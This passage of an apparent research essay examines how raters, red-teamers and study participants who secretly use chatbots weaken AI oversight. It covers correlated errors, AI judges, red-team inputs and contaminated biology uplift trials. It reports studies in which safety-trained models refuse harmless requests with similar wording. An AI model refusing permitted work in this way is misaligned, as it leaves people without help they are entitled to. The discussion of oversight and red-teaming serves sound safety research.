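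Asking a model for variety works well for producing the options that people choose between, and reasonably well for brainstorming prompts, but it can't show which options people would choose. A model can write one religious and one secular reply, but a developer still needs to ask people which they want to learn how many want each and who they are. Raters who secretly use a chatbot are also unlikely to ask it for variety, since each needs only one answer and never sees that hundreds of others have submitted the same one.

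## What oversight loses when raters and models make the same errors

Raters who submit the same chatbot's answers also submit the same mistakes. This matters most for oversight, the work of finding and correcting a model's errors during training, testing or use. People can check a model because their errors differ from the model's. A rater who copies a model also copies its errors, so the labels reveal fewer of the model's mistakes, even if more of the labels are correct.

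Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. Unaided raters accept 750 of the 900 correct answers and reject 50 of the 100 wrong ones, so 80% of their labels are right. If 40% of the labels instead come from the same model, which approves all its own answers, raters accept 810 correct answers and reject 30 wrong ones. The labels' accuracy rises to 84%, but a developer who investigates every rejected answer will find 30 errors instead of 50.

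### Whether people and models make different errors

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, compared human raters with Anthropic's Sonnet on 3,957 items, including lies told by models and dangerous plans made by AI agents. The most common answer from three unaided raters was right on 62.5% of items, and Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The raters were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse happened on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of them to trust would have been right on 78% of items.

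The correlation between errors was 0.41 for people and models, and 0.60 for Sonnet and Google's Gemini, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means both sources fail on exactly the same items. People were therefore a more independent check on a model than another model was, though far from fully independent. Some correlation is expected because some questions are hard for both people and models. The researchers chose tasks on which models still made many mistakes, and people may have less to add on tasks where models make fewer.

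*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) also found positively correlated errors in forecasts and in predictions of social science results. Telling the model to focus on factors others might have missed lowered the correlation but didn't reliably remove it.

They also worked out when a second opinion of uncertain quality is sure to help. They had in mind a person consulting a model, but the algebra also covers a developer who has a model's scores and adds human ones. Let e be the share of the variance in the model's scores that is error. Let δ be the lowest plausible covariance between the human scores and the truth (covariance measures how far two quantities move together), and let γ be the highest plausible covariance between the human errors and the model's. Giving the human scores some weight is guaranteed to improve on the model alone only if

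γ < δ × e

Suppose e is 0.3, the truth has a variance of 1, and the model's scores are scaled to predict it as well as possible. Human scores with a δ of 0.5 are sure to help if γ is below 0.15. Scores copied from the model follow the truth more closely, with a δ of 0.7, which raises the limit to 0.21. But they contain the same errors as the model's scores, so γ is also 0.21 and the gain is zero.

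### Better labels that catch fewer errors

Raters who consult a model don't always copy it, so they might keep their own corrections. Shi and colleagues tested this by giving raters one of two kinds of approved help. Some saw Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, each with a short reason. Others saw the question broken into parts, with Gemini's answers filled in where it was confident.

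| Help | Accuracy on all items | Accuracy where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 36.7% (Sonnet), 36.2% (Gemini) |
| Three possible answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% |
| Parts of the question answered by Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% |

With Gemini's help, raters' overall accuracy rose by two points, but their accuracy on items Gemini got wrong fell by two-fifths, so the gain came from items Gemini already got right. Help from either Sonnet or Gemini also made raters worse at recognising detailed unsafe plans. They recognised them 89.7% of the time alone, 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's.

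Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so differences between the groups may explain part of the change. Still, they tried to discourage deference by shuffling Sonnet's answers and hiding its confidence. On one set of items about lying, raters who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% of the time when Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another of its answers was right.

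### How many independent raters remain

Suppose 100 raters score the same answer. Their errors are independent, average out to zero and have the same variance, so the variance of their average score is a hundredth of one rater's. Now 30 of them submit the same model's verdict instead, and the model is about as accurate as one rater. Its error enters the total 30 times, which multiplies its variance by 30², or 900. As a fraction of one rater's variance, the variance of the average is

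(70 + 900) / 10,000 = 0.097

This is about what 10 independent raters would give (1/0.097 ≈ 10.3), so 11 people known to have worked alone would be more informative than these 100.

Most of the loss comes from not knowing which labels were copied from the model. A developer who knew could count the model's verdict once, alongside the 70 human verdicts, and have the equivalent of 71 independent raters.

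A more accurate model could still improve the average. If the model's error variance is v times a rater's, the variance of the average becomes (70 + 900v)/10,000 of a rater's, which is below the original 1/100 only if v is less than 1/30. The model therefore has to be more accurate than the average of the 30 ratings it replaced, and any consistent bias counts as part of its error.

That is a demanding standard, but it assumes that unaided raters err independently. If their errors had a correlation of 0.1, the average of 100 raters would be only about as accurate as that of nine independent ones, even without copying. Copying would then improve the average whenever v was below about 0.6, provided the model's errors were unrelated to people's. So copying does the most damage when the raters really were independent, and it might even help when they all shared a misconception.

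Preference datasets often have only one label per comparison, so a developer can't average several labels for a single item. In that case, the calculation applies to quantities estimated from many comparisons, such as how much people dislike vague answers, if the model errs in the same direction on all those comparisons.

### Why another company's chatbot is not an independent check

Evidence suggests that different models often make the same errors, which limits how much it helps if raters copy from a competitor's chatbot rather than the model under review. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models shared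 more of their errors, even after the researchers accounted for models from the same company.

Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so a fair measure of shared errors has to allow for accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from a measure called error consistency:

k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

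"Observed" is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and "expected" is what that share would be if their errors were independent. For two models that are each right 90% of the time, the expected share is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. If the observed share is 91%, k is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to account for which wrong answer each model gave and the probability it assigned to each option.

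Among 130 models, this similarity rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers. The researchers then had nine models mark other models' free-text answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

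Goel and colleagues also trained a larger model on labels from a smaller one in 12 pairings. The larger model tended to improve more on tasks where the two had started out more different. This suggests that labels are valuable partly because they contain knowledge the model being trained lacks, which is a reason to want human labels even for a model that is already more accurate than its raters.

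Goel and colleagues worry that developers will rely more on AI oversight as models' mistakes become harder for people to find, while the AI overseers' mistakes become more alike. Their evidence is correlational and comes from older models answering multiple-choice questions.

Newer models also tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each agreed with the reference label 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the earlier formula for equivalent independent raters, the three judges were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Ten judges built from smaller open models had an error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

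Some of the errors that the leading models share may be mistakes in the reference labels, because an accurate judge would disagree with a mistaken label and be marked wrong. Adding random label mistakes hardly changed the result for the ten weaker judges, but mistaken labels matter more when judges appear to err on only 8% of pairs. A more independent panel can also be less accurate. A majority of the three leading judges was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a more varied panel of 11, equivalent to 3.8 independent judges.

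Even a different type of AI judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that decision models and language models agreed with each other more than with human labels. In the vaccination interviews from *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Llama's labels matched GPT-4's better than they matched unaided people's (an F1 of 0.62 against 0.44).

A rater who copies from a competitor's chatbot gives the developer roughly what another AI judge would, but costs a hundred times as much.

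### AI judges that appear to agree with people

Before relying on an AI judge, developers usually check how often it agrees with people. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which evaluates undesirable AI behaviour, is a typical case. Six people labelled 90 responses, with two people labelling each one. The AI judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time, and they agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. This check only works if the labellers don't use a chatbot themselves, and nothing suggests that these six did.

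Suppose an AI judge agrees with unaided people 70% of the time and with the chatbot that some raters use 95% of the time. If the contamination rate p is 0.35, the measured agreement is

0.65 × 70% + 0.35 × 95% ≈ 79%

The judge seems nine points better than it is. This is circular validation because the developer is partly testing one model against another and treating the result as human approval.

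Agreement between raters rises for the same reason. If two unaided raters agree 70% of the time, an unaided rater agrees with the chatbot just as often, and everyone who copies the chatbot gives the same answer, then two raters picked at random agree about 74% of the time. The developer would conclude that the labels were fairly reliable and that the AI judge agreed with people (79%) more often than people agreed with one another.

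Researchers often treat agreement between raters and models as a sign of quality. Schroeder and her colleagues point out that when raters have seen the model's suggestions, this interpretation requires confidence that the model's labels are *more* correct than the labels people would choose on their own. Seeing the suggestions also inflated the F1 scores in their experiment.

Independent human labels can expose a circular test. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, showed this with 60 search systems from a research competition. An AI evaluator called Umbrela and human assessors disagreed about which system was better in about 8% of pairs. The researchers then used Umbrela's judgements to reorder every system's results, as a developer might to improve a system. This improved the results, according to the human assessors. But when Umbrela also scored the reordered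 results, it disagreed with the human assessors on 18% of pairs. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with Umbrela but only 0.68 to 0.72 with the human assessors.

If the assessors had been copying Umbrela's labels, their scores would also have moved towards 0.95, and the problem would have been much harder to see. Dietz and colleagues describe a version of this, the "rubber-stamp effect", in which people asked to verify a model's labels come to approve them without much scrutiny.

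Model-written gold labels also limit how good a tested model can appear, as Soboroff points out in a passage quoted by Dietz and colleagues. If the answer key is right 80% of the time, a perfect model scores 80%, while a copy of the model that wrote it scores 100%. Kim and colleagues saw this effect when they used models' answers as the key: each judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. A contaminated key would have the same fault to a lesser degree, and would be most misleading about the newest and best models.

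### What a rater adds to the model's answer

If agreement can't show that raters are doing useful work, a developer needs a different measure. One candidate is Zhang, Pang and colleagues' scoring method for corrupted crowdsourcing data, which counts only the information a rater's answers add to a model's.

The method builds on peer prediction, which scores raters by comparing them with one another when nobody knows the correct answers. The requester first has a model answer the same questions. Then, among questions on which the model gave the same answer, the requester compares how often two raters agree on one question with how often their answers match across two different questions:

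score = agreement on the same question − agreement across different questions

When the model picked A, unaided raters might pick A 70% of the time. Two such raters answering different questions would match 58% of the time by chance (0.7² + 0.3²). If they match 70% of the time on the same question, the score is the difference, 0.12, because both are responding to something in the question that the model's answer doesn't capture. Two raters who copy the model would always answer A, so they would match 100% of the time whether the questions are the same or different, and their score would be zero.

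To test the method, Zhang and colleagues replaced some raters in real datasets with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or usually gave the most common answer. On 10,461 preference comparisons, an original rater had an 85% chance of scoring higher than a cheat, compared with 70% under the best older method. The advantage was smaller for labels of toxic comments, at 91% compared with 89%.

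The method works best when the requester uses the same model as the raters who cheat. In the preference data, GPT-4's labels at first appeared to share more information with a person's labels than two experts' labels shared with each other. The experts' labels shared more once the researchers accounted for a separate set of GPT-4 answers. Accounting for a different model's answers often left much of the link between copied and human labels. The theory also offers little protection against raters who work out an honest answer and then blend it with the chatbot's. The method needs several raters per question.

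A low score doesn't prove that a rater copied. Some of the original raters scored below the average cheater, perhaps because they had difficult questions or were cheating themselves. A careful rater whose view no other rater shares could also score near zero. If honest raters agree with the model on every question, they all score zero, because a developer who already has the model's answers learns nothing more from theirs. The measure is therefore more useful for deciding where human labels are worth buying than for deciding which raters to dismiss.

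### The weakness of unaided labels

One objection is that human judgement was never as reliable a check as this argument assumes. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that people contradicted themselves in two datasets of human feedback. One person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems harm ratings of 100 and 0, although the requests differed only in wording.

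These errors don't average out. On a 100-point scale, the less consistent half of raters judged prompts 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who pays for human oversight may therefore get more permissive ratings that don't reflect raters' considered opinions.

This is a serious problem for anyone who treats unaided labels as the truth, and it weakens the assumption behind the calculation with 100 raters. Copying is still a problem, though, because repeating a question exposes inconsistent raters but not those who ask the same chatbot both times. Filtering for consistency could therefore remove honest but unsure people and keep the copiers. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the filtering improves a trained model.

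Wu found that people rarely noticed when a page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. This supports the same objection, because if many raters have only weak preferences, a chatbot's verdict may not be replacing much. But the developer would still be better off knowing that raters have no firm view than receiving a chatbot's verdict labeled as theirs.

### When AI labels are more accurate

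A stronger objection is that AI labels are often better. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini on questions about facts, long documents, reasoning and deception. The model was right 68.9% of the time, while the majority answer from unaided people was right 49.9% of the time. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items. A system that chose between the two according to their confidence reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points over the model alone.

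Experts don't necessarily judge better than models. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), a pair of specially trained models judged 56 of 89 management research pitches correctly, while the majority vote of a panel of 48 experts was correct on 37. The experts were right on 13 pitches that the models got wrong.

Those 13 pitches and that 8.9% of items are useful only if someone can identify them. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and source, and even with the best rule for each, the results averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. On this evidence, a developer who wants the most accurate labels on such tasks would do better to buy AI feedback, and raters who covertly copy from a good model might not harm the labels.

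That conclusion holds when the developer only needs accurate labels. If the task is to mark which support tickets mention a refund, it hardly matters that a few labels share a model's errors. Shared errors matter much more when the labels are used to test an AI judge, score a new model or find faults that models have in common. Labels copied from the model under review can't reveal any of its errors, however accurate that model is.

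An outside check can also help without settling who is right, by showing the developer which disagreements to investigate by running the code, consulting a document or asking a specialist. When only one of the rater and the model was right, the unaided raters in Shi and colleagues' data were right 45% of the time, and the experts judging the research pitches were right 29% of the time. Investigating these disagreements would uncover many of the model's errors. If the raters had copied the model, there would be few disagreements to investigate.

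*LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) argues that the gold standard for evaluating search engines must come from people, since only someone with a real information need can tell whether a result is useful. This is convincing for usefulness, which depends on the person, but less so for facts, where a measurement or a program's test result can be a better standard than either people or models and is independent of both.

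The share of errors that only people catch will probably shrink as models improve, and Xu and colleagues used a small model when stronger ones now exist. Unaided raters may eventually catch too few errors that the model misses to justify their cost on a given task. A developer can find this out only by comparing the model with people who worked without a model.

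## Red-team inputs written with a model's help

People can catch a model's mistake only after an input provokes it. Red-teamers supply such inputs, including ones nobody at the company foresaw.

The results also have to support a claim about the model in ordinary use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets three conditions for this: the test needs enough inputs, the inputs must resemble those the model will meet, and passing must reflect something more general than handling those particular inputs. Writing the inputs with a chatbot makes the first condition easy to meet but risks failing the other two.

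### Declared and undeclared machine-written inputs

Developers openly use models for red-teaming. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on a family of its models, describes automated red-teaming alongside human red-teaming. *SafetyPrompts* (2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets and found that 21 of the 102 released since 2023 were written entirely by models. A developer who orders model-written inputs knows where they came from and can hire people to look for what they miss.

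If those people secretly use a chatbot, the developer pays for a second batch of much the same inputs and wrongly believes it has covered the gaps. The mistake can also spread to later tests. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) describes using GPT-4 to generate further test data from red-teamers' prompts. If a chatbot had written those prompts, models would have produced the whole test, although the records would show it as originating in a human exercise.

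No published study appears to have measured how often red-teamers use a model to help write their inputs, and Veselovsky and colleagues' estimates cover only summary writing. Inventing hundreds of harmful requests is tiring, which makes a chatbot tempting, but chatbots refuse to write some of these requests.

In *From Seed to Harvest*, Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) ran into these refusals when they asked four models to write test prompts for image generators. Given a human-written example, the models produced 27,650 of the 28,000 prompts the researchers wanted. The missing 1% matters mostly because the models refused on particularly sensitive prompts. Without an example, all four models gave refusals, and the researchers settled for a much smaller set of 1,050. A red-teamer who asks a chatbot to invent harmful requests without giving it an example is in the same situation.

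When a chatbot refuses to help write a prompt, some red-teamers will write it themselves, which would leave the most dangerous topics with the least contamination. Others will switch to a milder topic that the chatbot will help with. The dataset would then be missing prompts on the dangerous topic, and nobody could tell by reading the prompts that remain.

### How a narrow test lowers the failure rate

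Suppose 95% of the inputs that people write are of familiar types, on which a model fails 1% of the time, and 5% are unusual, perhaps because of the writer's dialect or personal situation. The model fails on 20% of the unusual ones. Its overall failure rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%

If model-written inputs leave only 1% of the test unusual, the measured rate is

0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 20% = 1.19%

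The same model now looks almost 40% safer. The developer also gets a misleading picture of what to fix, because unusual inputs cause about half of the failures in the first test and only a sixth in the second.

A drop this large requires a lot of copying. If the chatbot never writes an unusual input, it has to write 80% of the test to cut the unusual share from 5% to 1%. At a contamination rate of 30%, the unusual share is 3.5% and the measured failure rate is about 1.67%. That error is modest in a single test, but it could easily mislead a developer who compares successive models. If red-teamers started using chatbots between two tests, an unchanged model would seem to fail 15% less often.

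A developer can partly correct for this by sorting the inputs by type and weighting each type's failure rate by how common that type is in real use. The developer would need to know those frequencies, and the test would need to include enough unusual inputs to show their 20% failure rate. Types of input that nobody wrote would still be missing from the estimate.

Some tests end without a single failure, and Kaur gives a formula for how much such a clean result is worth. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model produces harmful output on 1% of inputs or on only 0.5%. A clean result on n inputs is more likely from the safer model by a factor of

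(0.995 / 0.99)ⁿ

With 520 inputs, the size of one widely used benchmark, the factor is about 14, which is fairly strong evidence. If the harm occurs only on unusual inputs, and chatbot use has cut their share to a fifth of what it was, as in the example above, the two rates become 0.2% and 0.1%. The factor then falls to 1.7, and the developer would need about 2,600 inputs to get evidence as strong as before. Even that may be too few, because the formula treats inputs as roughly independent, and a chatbot's prompts may be near-copies of one another.

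A failure found in testing, such as a model giving dangerous advice, is a real problem regardless of who or what wrote the prompt. Contamination mostly weakens the reassurance a developer can take from finding few or no failures.

### What each kind of input finds

The best recent evidence on variety comes from *RealityTest* (2026), in which researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute asked 784 people in 49 countries what they would say to find out whether they were talking to an AI. Only 31% of the responses were direct questions. Other people asked whether the speaker was married, for instance, or suggested a video call. The researchers compared the human questions with 100 machine-written ones, using a measure of how far apart two texts are in meaning. The average distance between two human questions was 0.85, compared with 0.53 between two machine-written ones. Even among the direct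 human questions, it was 0.78.

This variety affected the results. The researchers asked 17 text models the direct questions written by humans and recorded whether each model admitted to being an AI. The wording of the question accounted for 26% of the variation in the results, and the choice of model for 18%. Even the model that admitted it most often did so less than half the time for a substantial number of wordings. However, the study doesn't report how often models would have failed on the machine-written questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 80 of those 100 questions, so other models or better instructions might have produced more variety.

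Rashid, Yang and colleagues at Google (2026) did compare failure rates in *NodeSyn*. They tested four leading language models with queries about medical advice and self-harm from several sources. A model failed if it answered a medical question without any disclaimer or responded to a self-harm query in a harmful or risky way. The table gives averages across the four models.

| Source of the queries | Failures, medical advice | Failures, self-harm |
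|---|---|---|
| People | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| A model with ordinary instructions | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| NodeSyn, a guided method | 29.8% | 16.5% |

Ordinary machine-written queries exposed fewer failures than human ones in seven of the eight comparisons (four models, two topics), while the guided queries exposed more in all eight. A model can write a harder test than people did, but this one had a lot of help. The researchers had trained a model on 2,576 expert-made examples to divide each subject into detailed topics. They then had a model search for published accounts of real harms and note which groups of people they affected, and wrote the queries from that material. A red-teamer who just asks a chatbot for 50 risky medical questions will probably get results closer to the middle row.

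The comparison could have used stronger human queries. The ones it used came from existing datasets, and the self-harm queries came from a study of social media posts, whose writers weren't trying to test a model. An AI judge scored the responses, and human reviewers found errors in 8.6% of the cases they checked. The guided queries are better at finding problems, but their higher failure rate doesn't mean that 30% of real medical questions would go wrong.

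Quaye and colleagues' results for image generators are more mixed. Their 1,000 human-written prompts named 58 places, while the 1,050 prompts that models wrote without examples named 130. When models built on the human prompts, they named 535 places, but in a set 28 times as large. The wider coverage is an advantage, though the researchers had instructed the models to vary the geography. Naming a city is also easier than knowing what its residents would ask for, and the researchers warn that some of these prompts may rely on stereotypes. One automatic detector flagged images from the large set as unsafe more often than images from the human prompts (36% against 15%), but two others flagged them less often (31% against 41%, and 12% against 18%).

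Machine-written inputs can also be too easy because they are unrealistic. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 language models played the same customers making requests of an AI customer service agent. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with a simulated customer. The simulated customers tended to supply every detail at the start and stay pleasant when things went wrong. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. Instructing one model to behave more like the people in the study made some of its habits more realistic but reduced its overall resemblance to them.

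These were shopping and airline tasks, so the percentages are weak evidence about safety tests. But a safety test should also include the vague, impatient messages that the simulated customers left out. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which used similar shopping tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. On the hardest tasks, the simulated users made the agent look worse than it was with people.

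*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that automated red-teaming now outperforms human red-teaming on established benchmarks. It also cites evidence that the harms these benchmarks miss are concentrated in languages other than English and in non-Western settings. Benchmark scores can't show whether people would have found those harms, because the benchmarks count only the harms their designers chose in advance.

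Human-written red-team datasets also have gaps. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who make or reuse red-team datasets. Nineteen worked only with single messages, although some failures appear only in longer conversations. None had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science. One interviewee deliberately used model-written prompts to cover many topics and human-written ones for nuance and rare cases. That is a sensible split, but the dataset loses the nuance and rare cases if the human writers use a chatbot.

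Machine-written inputs can also spare people distress. Rashid and colleagues point out that people who write prompts about self-harm or sexual violence have to imagine distressing situations repeatedly. A red-teamer who has a chatbot write the worst of these prompts may be avoiding that distress rather than being lazy, and a developer could meet that need by openly using a model for those topics.

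### The same inputs in safety training

Red-team inputs often also become training data, as they did for Anthropic's early assistant. If a chatbot phrases all the harmful requests in that data, a model trained on it may learn to recognise the chatbot's phrasing along with the harm.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) show in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones with similar wording. They trained small open models to refuse harmful requests, then tested them on the same requests with the harmful part removed. A request for help with a fake testimonial video, for example, became a request for help with a video. One model refused about 4% of these harmless versions before the training and 71% afterwards, even though the training had also included ordinary harmless requests with helpful answers. When the researchers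 reworded the harmless versions to be much less like the originals, refusals fell to 45%. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) offers a similar explanation, that models come to associate refusal with superficial patterns in harmful prompts.

As a remedy, Xue and colleagues tested adding harmless examples that closely matched the harmful ones. One model refused 96% of a set of school maths problems after training with about 22,000 general harmless examples, but only 1% after training with 248 matched examples instead. However, the matched examples also led the model to comply with more harmful requests, 8% instead of about 1% on one benchmark.

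Chatbots tend to write complete, polite and explicit sentences. A model trained on harmful requests in this style might refuse harmless requests that share it, including messages that people have asked a chatbot to tidy up. This follows fairly directly from the experiments. The model might also fail to refuse harmful requests that are terse, misspelt or in dialect, but this is more speculative, because Xue and colleagues measured how refusals spread to harmless requests and did not compare training examples written by people with ones written by chatbots. Larger models with more varied training may also depend less on wording. Still, *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a model's refusal of one wording doesn't show that it will refuse the same request in another.

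A developer may not notice the problem if the same red-teamers, using the same chatbot, supply both the training examples and the test. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests in the chatbot's style and 90% of those in other styles. If 95% of the test requests are in the chatbot's style, the model refuses 98.6% of the test. If only 20% of real users' harmful requests are in that style, the model refuses 91.8% of them, and its failure rate is nearly six times its failure rate on the test.

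## Human performance baselines when participants may use AI

If some of the people who take a test to set a human baseline secretly use a chatbot, the baseline partly measures a model.

How much that matters depends on which people the testers meant to measure. Testers use three kinds of human baseline, each to answer a different question.

| Who takes the test | Question the baseline answers |
|---|---|
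| People without AI | Can the model do what people can do on their own? |
| People with ordinary tools | What could people already do if this model did not exist? |
| People with AI | Does the model working alone match a person who works with AI? |

The second baseline changes as ordinary tools do. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 researchers who run uplift studies, experiments that measure how much better people do a task with AI than without it. One of them pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had the AI assistant Copilot, so a study of Copilot measures its benefit relative to autocomplete. Someone using a search engine in 2021 worked without a chatbot's help, but in 2026 they see model-written summaries above the results and may regard a chatbot as an ordinary tool.

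*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) notes that many capability thresholds in safety policies, the levels of ability at which a developer promises to act, don't specify whether the people in the comparison have AI. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) want developers to measure how far a model increases a user's ability to cause harm beyond what "conventional tools" already enable. The measured increase could be large if conventional tools means a library and a search engine, but close to zero if the term includes last year's chatbots.

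### Which way the error points

Suppose people average 50 on a test without AI and 80 with it. If 30% of a supposedly unaided group secretly use AI, the group averages 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 80 = 59. A model that scores 55 then falls four points below the measured human baseline, even though it scores five points above what people average without AI.

Covert use distorts an uplift study in a similar way. Researchers randomly assign some participants to a group with AI and the rest to a control group without it. The AI group averages 80 and the control group 59, so AI seems to add 21 points when it really adds 30. If c is the share of the control group that uses AI,

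measured effect = (1 − c) × true effect

This assumes that control participants who use AI gain as much from it as the AI group does. If they use a weaker free chatbot and gain only 20 points, the control group averages 56 and the measured effect is 24. If those who cheat are the ones who most need help, and they gain 45 points, the measured effect falls to 16.5.

The formula also assumes that everyone in the AI group uses the AI. If only 90% do, that group averages 77 and the measured effect is 18, or (0.9 − 0.3) × 30. Finally, the formula assumes that nobody passes AI-written material to participants who follow the rules. Paskov and colleagues call such sharing "spillover" and use "contamination" only for a control participant's own use of AI.

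Researchers who know c can correct the diluted estimate by dividing it by 1 − c. Here, 21 / 0.7 recovers the true effect of 30 points. Kelly and colleagues recommend that researchers first compare the groups as assigned, regardless of whether people followed their assignment, and then estimate the effect among those who did as a check. The second estimate requires an accurate value of c. A researcher who believed that 10% of the control group had used AI, when 30% had, would calculate an effect of about 23 points.

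Removing the rule-breakers can still leave a bias. Suppose the 30% who cheat would have scored 40 on their own and the others about 54. With the cheaters removed, the control group averages 54, while the AI group still contains its share of weak participants. The estimated benefit of AI is then 26 points, which is closer to the true effect than 21 but still too low.

### How a dangerous ability can go unnoticed

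Developers run some uplift studies to test whether a model would help a novice do serious harm, for example with a biological weapon. A finding of little uplift is reassuring, but covert AI use in the control group makes that finding more likely.

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that adds at least 25 points to a novice's score. A model that adds 30 should trigger them, but if more than one in six control participants use AI, the measured effect drops below 25 and the safeguards are not triggered. The developer has little reason to question a low figure, because it hoped for one.

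Small studies are especially vulnerable to contamination. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, including an Anthropic laboratory trial with eight participants and a pilot with five people in each group. If one person in a control group of five uses AI on a phone, c is 20%. Larger studies lose sensitivity too, because at a c of 30% researchers need about twice as many participants to have the same chance of detecting the effect.

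A human baseline contaminated by AI use is too high. This error is fairly harmless to a claim that a model is "superhuman", because a model that beats the inflated baseline would probably beat an accurate one by more. The error is more serious when it leads testers to conclude that a model is still below human level and become less cautious.

### AI use in the control groups of biology trials

Few researchers have measured c. The best example is a trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that together model the steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Seventy-seven participants could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 could use only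 the internet.

The researchers took unusually strict measures to keep the control group from getting AI help. Participants worked in person, on laptops and phones that the study provided. Firewalls blocked chatbots, AI summaries in search results, email, and messaging apps. Participants could read discussion forums but not post on them, and the two groups worked in separate rooms. The rules also forbade studying the topic at home, but the firewalls could not enforce this.

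In an exit survey, four of the 76 control participants (5%) said they had occasionally used AI, in at most a quarter of sessions. Excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

People under-report AI use. In the 2023 Prolific experiment, only 11 of the 31 participants who had clearly used AI admitted it. If control participants in the biology trial under-reported at the same rate, about 11 of them used AI, which puts c at 15%. The largest difference between the groups was 13.5 points, in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the control group succeeded. Correcting for a c of 15% would raise that difference to about 16 points, which is an upper estimate because the reported use was only occasional.

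Covert AI use doesn't explain the trial's main result, either. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6% of the control group. Under the formula's assumptions, contamination shrinks a benefit towards zero but can't turn it into a deficit. The bigger problem was that only nine people finished across both groups, far fewer than planned, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit.

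Between the second week and the eighth, control participants became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while participants who had AI came to rate its help lower. The temptation to cheat may therefore grow over a long trial, even if cheating wouldn't help much.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio gave 57 novices written and coding problems in biology, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. The researchers barred control participants from using language models and told them to search through Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI summaries. The study's platform logged every call to a model, but such a log misses a chatbot open in another window. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule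 out such use. Their main argument against it is that most participants on the written tasks were staff working in person for an hourly wage, with no bonus for good answers, so they had little reason to cheat.

Not offering a bonus for quality is a sensible precaution, though the EPFL workers in 2023 had no such bonus either and used AI to finish sooner. Hourly pay removes most of that incentive, but workers may still use AI out of boredom.

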